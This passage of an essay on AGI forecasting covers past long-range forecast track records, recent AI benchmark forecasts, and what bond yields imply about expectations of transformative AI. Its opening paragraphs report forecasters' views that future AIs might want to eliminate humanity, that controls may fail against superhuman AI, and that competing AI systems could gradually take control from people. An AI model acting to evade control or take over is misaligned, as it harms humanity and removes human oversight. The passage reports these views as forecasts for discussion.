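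Other forecasters who take the danger seriously think his forecast is probably too early. Mowshowitz thinks people could realistically lose control of the future in 2027 but probably won't, and he worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. Alexander thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs capable of eliminating humanity will want to. He is encouraged that today's language models seem friendly and that AI may help give later systems good values. One of the main disagreements between Erdil and Kokotajlo was also over how much comfort to take from the behaviour of current AI.

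Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control in other ways even if they can't fully trust its values. *AI 2027* agrees for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail against superhuman AI.

People could lose control without an AI takeover. Karpathy thinks the most likely outcome is that people gradually lose their understanding and control of what happens, as competing AI systems act more and more independently for different owners. In the same interview, he predicted that economic growth would stay at 2%.

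## Past long-range forecasts and what bond prices imply

Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet, but people have made forecasts over similar periods for more than a century, and many of those can be. As Fisher and Severini recount, the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He started from the growth of coal extraction, much as von Foerster later started from population and arrived at November 2026. Both dates have now passed. A few famous failures or successes are easy to find, so scoring a whole list of forecasts is more useful.

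### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". About 45% were accurate by this standard, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016).

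The experts gave their highest ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their lowest to human hibernation (two separate forecasts), nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap missile defence. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, but none of the other eight fields, which included transport, health, materials and lifestyle, scored above 50% (Albright 2002, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*).

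The economist John Kay noticed the same pattern in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He wrote that someone in 1966 who extended the recent pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Some of the missing innovations, such as fully automated grocery stores, were technically possible, but people didn't want them.

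Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. This might have been loose wording, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser points out that this covers probabilities from 17% to 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought each innovation on the main list was more than 83% likely.

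Kahn and Wiener did well at forecasting computing but badly at forecasting medicine, transport and home life. Their record therefore gives more support to forecasts that AI will keep improving than to forecasts that it will transform those other fields. AI might change this pattern by doing the research in those fields too, but more research would not have rescued forecasts that failed because people didn't want the technology, such as digging canals with nuclear explosives.

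### How much a track record can show

A 45% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were, and nobody asked a comparison group in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence in other collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new study. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them.

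Many forecasts were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, a phrase that could describe a chess computer or AGI. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Few had much reason to try hard, because even the organisers of the best-known exercises never checked the results.

Precise forecasts can also look better than they are. Muehlhauser's examples include a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was less than 3% too high. But most of that carbon dioxide was already in the air in 1972. The concentration rose by about 42 parts per million by 2000, and the forecast had implied a rise of 53, so the predicted rise was about a quarter too high. Forecasts of population or the housing stock in 2050 have the same advantage,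 because much of what they count already exists.

One study avoids several of these problems. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible border changes and secessions. Each answer received a Brier score:

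score = (probability − outcome)<sup>2</sup>

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 90% probability would score 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it didn't. The average scores were:

| | Experts on the topic | Other forecasters | Always giving the average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
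| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Both groups did better than a forecaster who knew how often such events would happen but not where. Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Accuracy fell as the forecast period lengthened, and it fell 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, since the events are uncommon and have known causes. They acknowledge that only four of the 1988 forecasters were nuclear experts, and that people could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero. Still, the results show that some 25-year forecasts can be useful. They give less reason to trust forecasts about AGI, because forecasters have no historical frequency to base them on.

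### Recent forecasts of AI

In the LEAP survey's first three rounds in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026, with AI. To see how early this was, suppose the chance was the same every year. Over *T* years, a yearly chance *f* adds up to:

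total chance = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*T*</sup>

A 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year, or less than 10% within the first year and a half. The experts probably expected AI to improve over time, so their implied chance for 2026 would be even lower.

One early success can't show that 60% was a bad forecast, but several other results also suggest that the experts underestimated AI progress. Only 23% of them expected AI to solve nearly all of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

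In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. It solved only five of the 15 problems, so the result may be partly luck. But the Forecasting Research Institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

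People who expected fast progress have done better. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, half of whom expected AI to beat human workers at every task by 2030:

| | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
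| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. Among these forecasters, those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner. Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks one year ahead therefore does little to show whose AGI date to believe.

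It is less clear that forecasts of economic effects have been too low. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, even though the forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but revenue also grew nearly fivefold in a year. However, $30.4 billion in revenue equals only about 0.1% of US GDP, and a company's sales don't measure how much its customers benefit.

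Forecasts of how much people use AI at work look about right so far. The median LEAP expert in 2025 expected it to assist 18% of US working hours in 2030. Estimates for 2024 range from about 3% to 4%, so steady percentage growth to 18% would have put the share between 5% and 6% by August 2026. Harvard's tracker found 5.3%. AI revenue can grow faster than this share because agents that work unattended bring in money without adding to the hours people spend using AI.

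Leaders of AI companies have made much bolder economic forecasts. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so he could still be right. Most other forecasts of growth and jobs can't be judged yet either. Evidence that experts underestimated AI's abilities is a good reason to expect AGI sooner than they did, but a much weaker reason to raise their forecasts of its economic effects.

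### The interest rate test

Bond prices are another way to gauge what people expect, because investors lose money if they are wrong. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) to test whether investors expect AI to transform the world.

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. So do people who expect to be dead. If enough people thought this way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start with a standard formula:

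*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. *ρ* measures how much people prefer having money now to having it later, and it rises with the risk of extinction. *σ* measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary from year to year. Chow and colleagues set *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% yearly risk of human extinction would add roughly five percentage points to the rate.

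They found that higher real rates did tend to precede faster growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They also found a link between real rates and expected growth in a larger group of countries. Other researchers, who mostly used different measures of inflation or shorter-term rates, have found a weak or even negative relationship.

The yield on a 30-year bond is roughly the average of the yearly rates over those 30 years. Suppose investors were certain that consumption per person would grow 1% a year until 2036, and that AI would then raise growth to 10% a year until 2056. The yearly real interest rate would be 2% for the first ten years and 11% for the next twenty, so the 30-year real yield would be about 8%. If investors were certain of 1% growth throughout, the yield would be 2%.

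When investors are unsure whether the boom will happen, long-term yields rise less than one might expect. A promise of one dollar in 30 years is worth about 55 cents today if growth stays at 1%, but only 10 cents if the boom happens, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. If investors give the boom a 20% chance, the promise is worth 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 10, or about 46 cents, a yield of only 2.6%. Even a 50% chance would raise the yield only to 3.8%. Low long-term yields are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of a boom, but they only weakly suggest that investors give it no chance.

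### Real yields in late 2026

The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are a fairly direct measure of real interest rates. The 30-year real yield was 3.19% on 23 November 2026, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German financial site aktiencheck.de. That is high by recent standards. Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026) gives a historical average of 1.14% and a low of −0.44% in November 2021. The yield was 2.58% as recently as December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026).

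In the example above, a yield of 3.19% would imply a 36% chance of the boom if *ρ* were 1%, but no chance if *ρ* were 2.2%, and nobody knows *ρ* precisely enough to choose between those values.

The recent rise also has more ordinary explanations. The 30-year real yield reached 2.973% at an auction in August, the highest in nearly 25 years, and Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) blamed inflation from the war in Iran and heavy borrowing by governments and companies. The ten-year real yield jumped from 2.66% to 2.91% over four trading days in November, which a second *US-Anleihen* article (2026) attributed to investors expecting the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates further.

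AI companies are among the heavy borrowers. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Borrowing on that scale pushes up interest rates while the data centres are being built, whether or not AI later makes everyone richer.

### Yields around AI model releases

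One way to separate AI's effect on bond yields from other influences is to look at how yields move when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If investors saw these releases as steps towards explosive growth or extinction, long-term yields should have risen.

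Bond yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters predicted that general AI would arrive sooner. An earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered 15 release dates and found a fall of about 0.12 percentage points.

To check whether the fall was due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis thousands of times with randomly chosen dates. After correcting for the number of bonds they had tested, they found that the fall was statistically significant within 15 trading days of a release but not within 30. The size of the effect is also a little suspicious. Thirty falls of 0.1 points would add up to three points, yet long-term real yields rose over those three years, so other news must have pushed them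 up by more than that.

In a simple version of the interest rate model, the average AI release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. The extreme outcome could be extinction or unlimited abundance, because money would be useless in both. It would be odd for investors to become more pessimistic about growth when AI turned out better than expected, though they could have become less worried about extinction.

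Other explanations don't require either change. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes US government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. Investors would then accept a lower yield after good news about AI. The gains from AI might also go mostly to wealthy people, who save a large share of their income and would buy more bonds.

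Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Investors evidently react to news about AI, but it isn't clear what they conclude from it.

### Why the test could fail

Even a correctly predicted boom might not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect of economic growth on saving may depend on the kind of growth. If AI led to wonderful new products, such as a treatment for ageing, people might save more to afford them. They might also save more if they cared mainly about keeping up with their neighbours, or feared that AI would take their jobs while making other people rich. The prospect of extinction should still raise rates, because these objections don't apply to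 it.

On the other hand, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives a reason for rates to rise more than the basic formula predicts. In his model, the people who own the most wealth when transformative AI arrives get the largest share of its income, so nobody wants to lend their capital at low rates beforehand. This competition raises one-year interest rates in the model from about 3% to 10–16%, far above actual rates.

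Investors may also be wrong, or may not have considered the question. When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, they concluded from the low yields at the time that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating it. Few bond traders have to take a view on 2050, since their employers judge them on much shorter periods. One commenter in *AGI and the EMH*, a discussion of the argument, suggested that traders might ignore transformative AI because they see no way to profit from predicting it.

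Someone who expects AGI could make a lot of money years before it arrives by betting against long-term bonds, but only if enough other investors begin to expect it too and yields rise. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end loses about 40% of its value if its yield rises from 3.19% to 5%. If expectations took ten years to change, the cost of keeping the bet open could use up much of the gain. If they changed only when AI was about to kill everyone, the investor would have no time to spend the profit.

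High yields can also mislead. In January 2000, near the peak of the internet boom, the ten-year US real yield reached a record 4.41%. The US economy then grew by less than 2% a year over the following decade.
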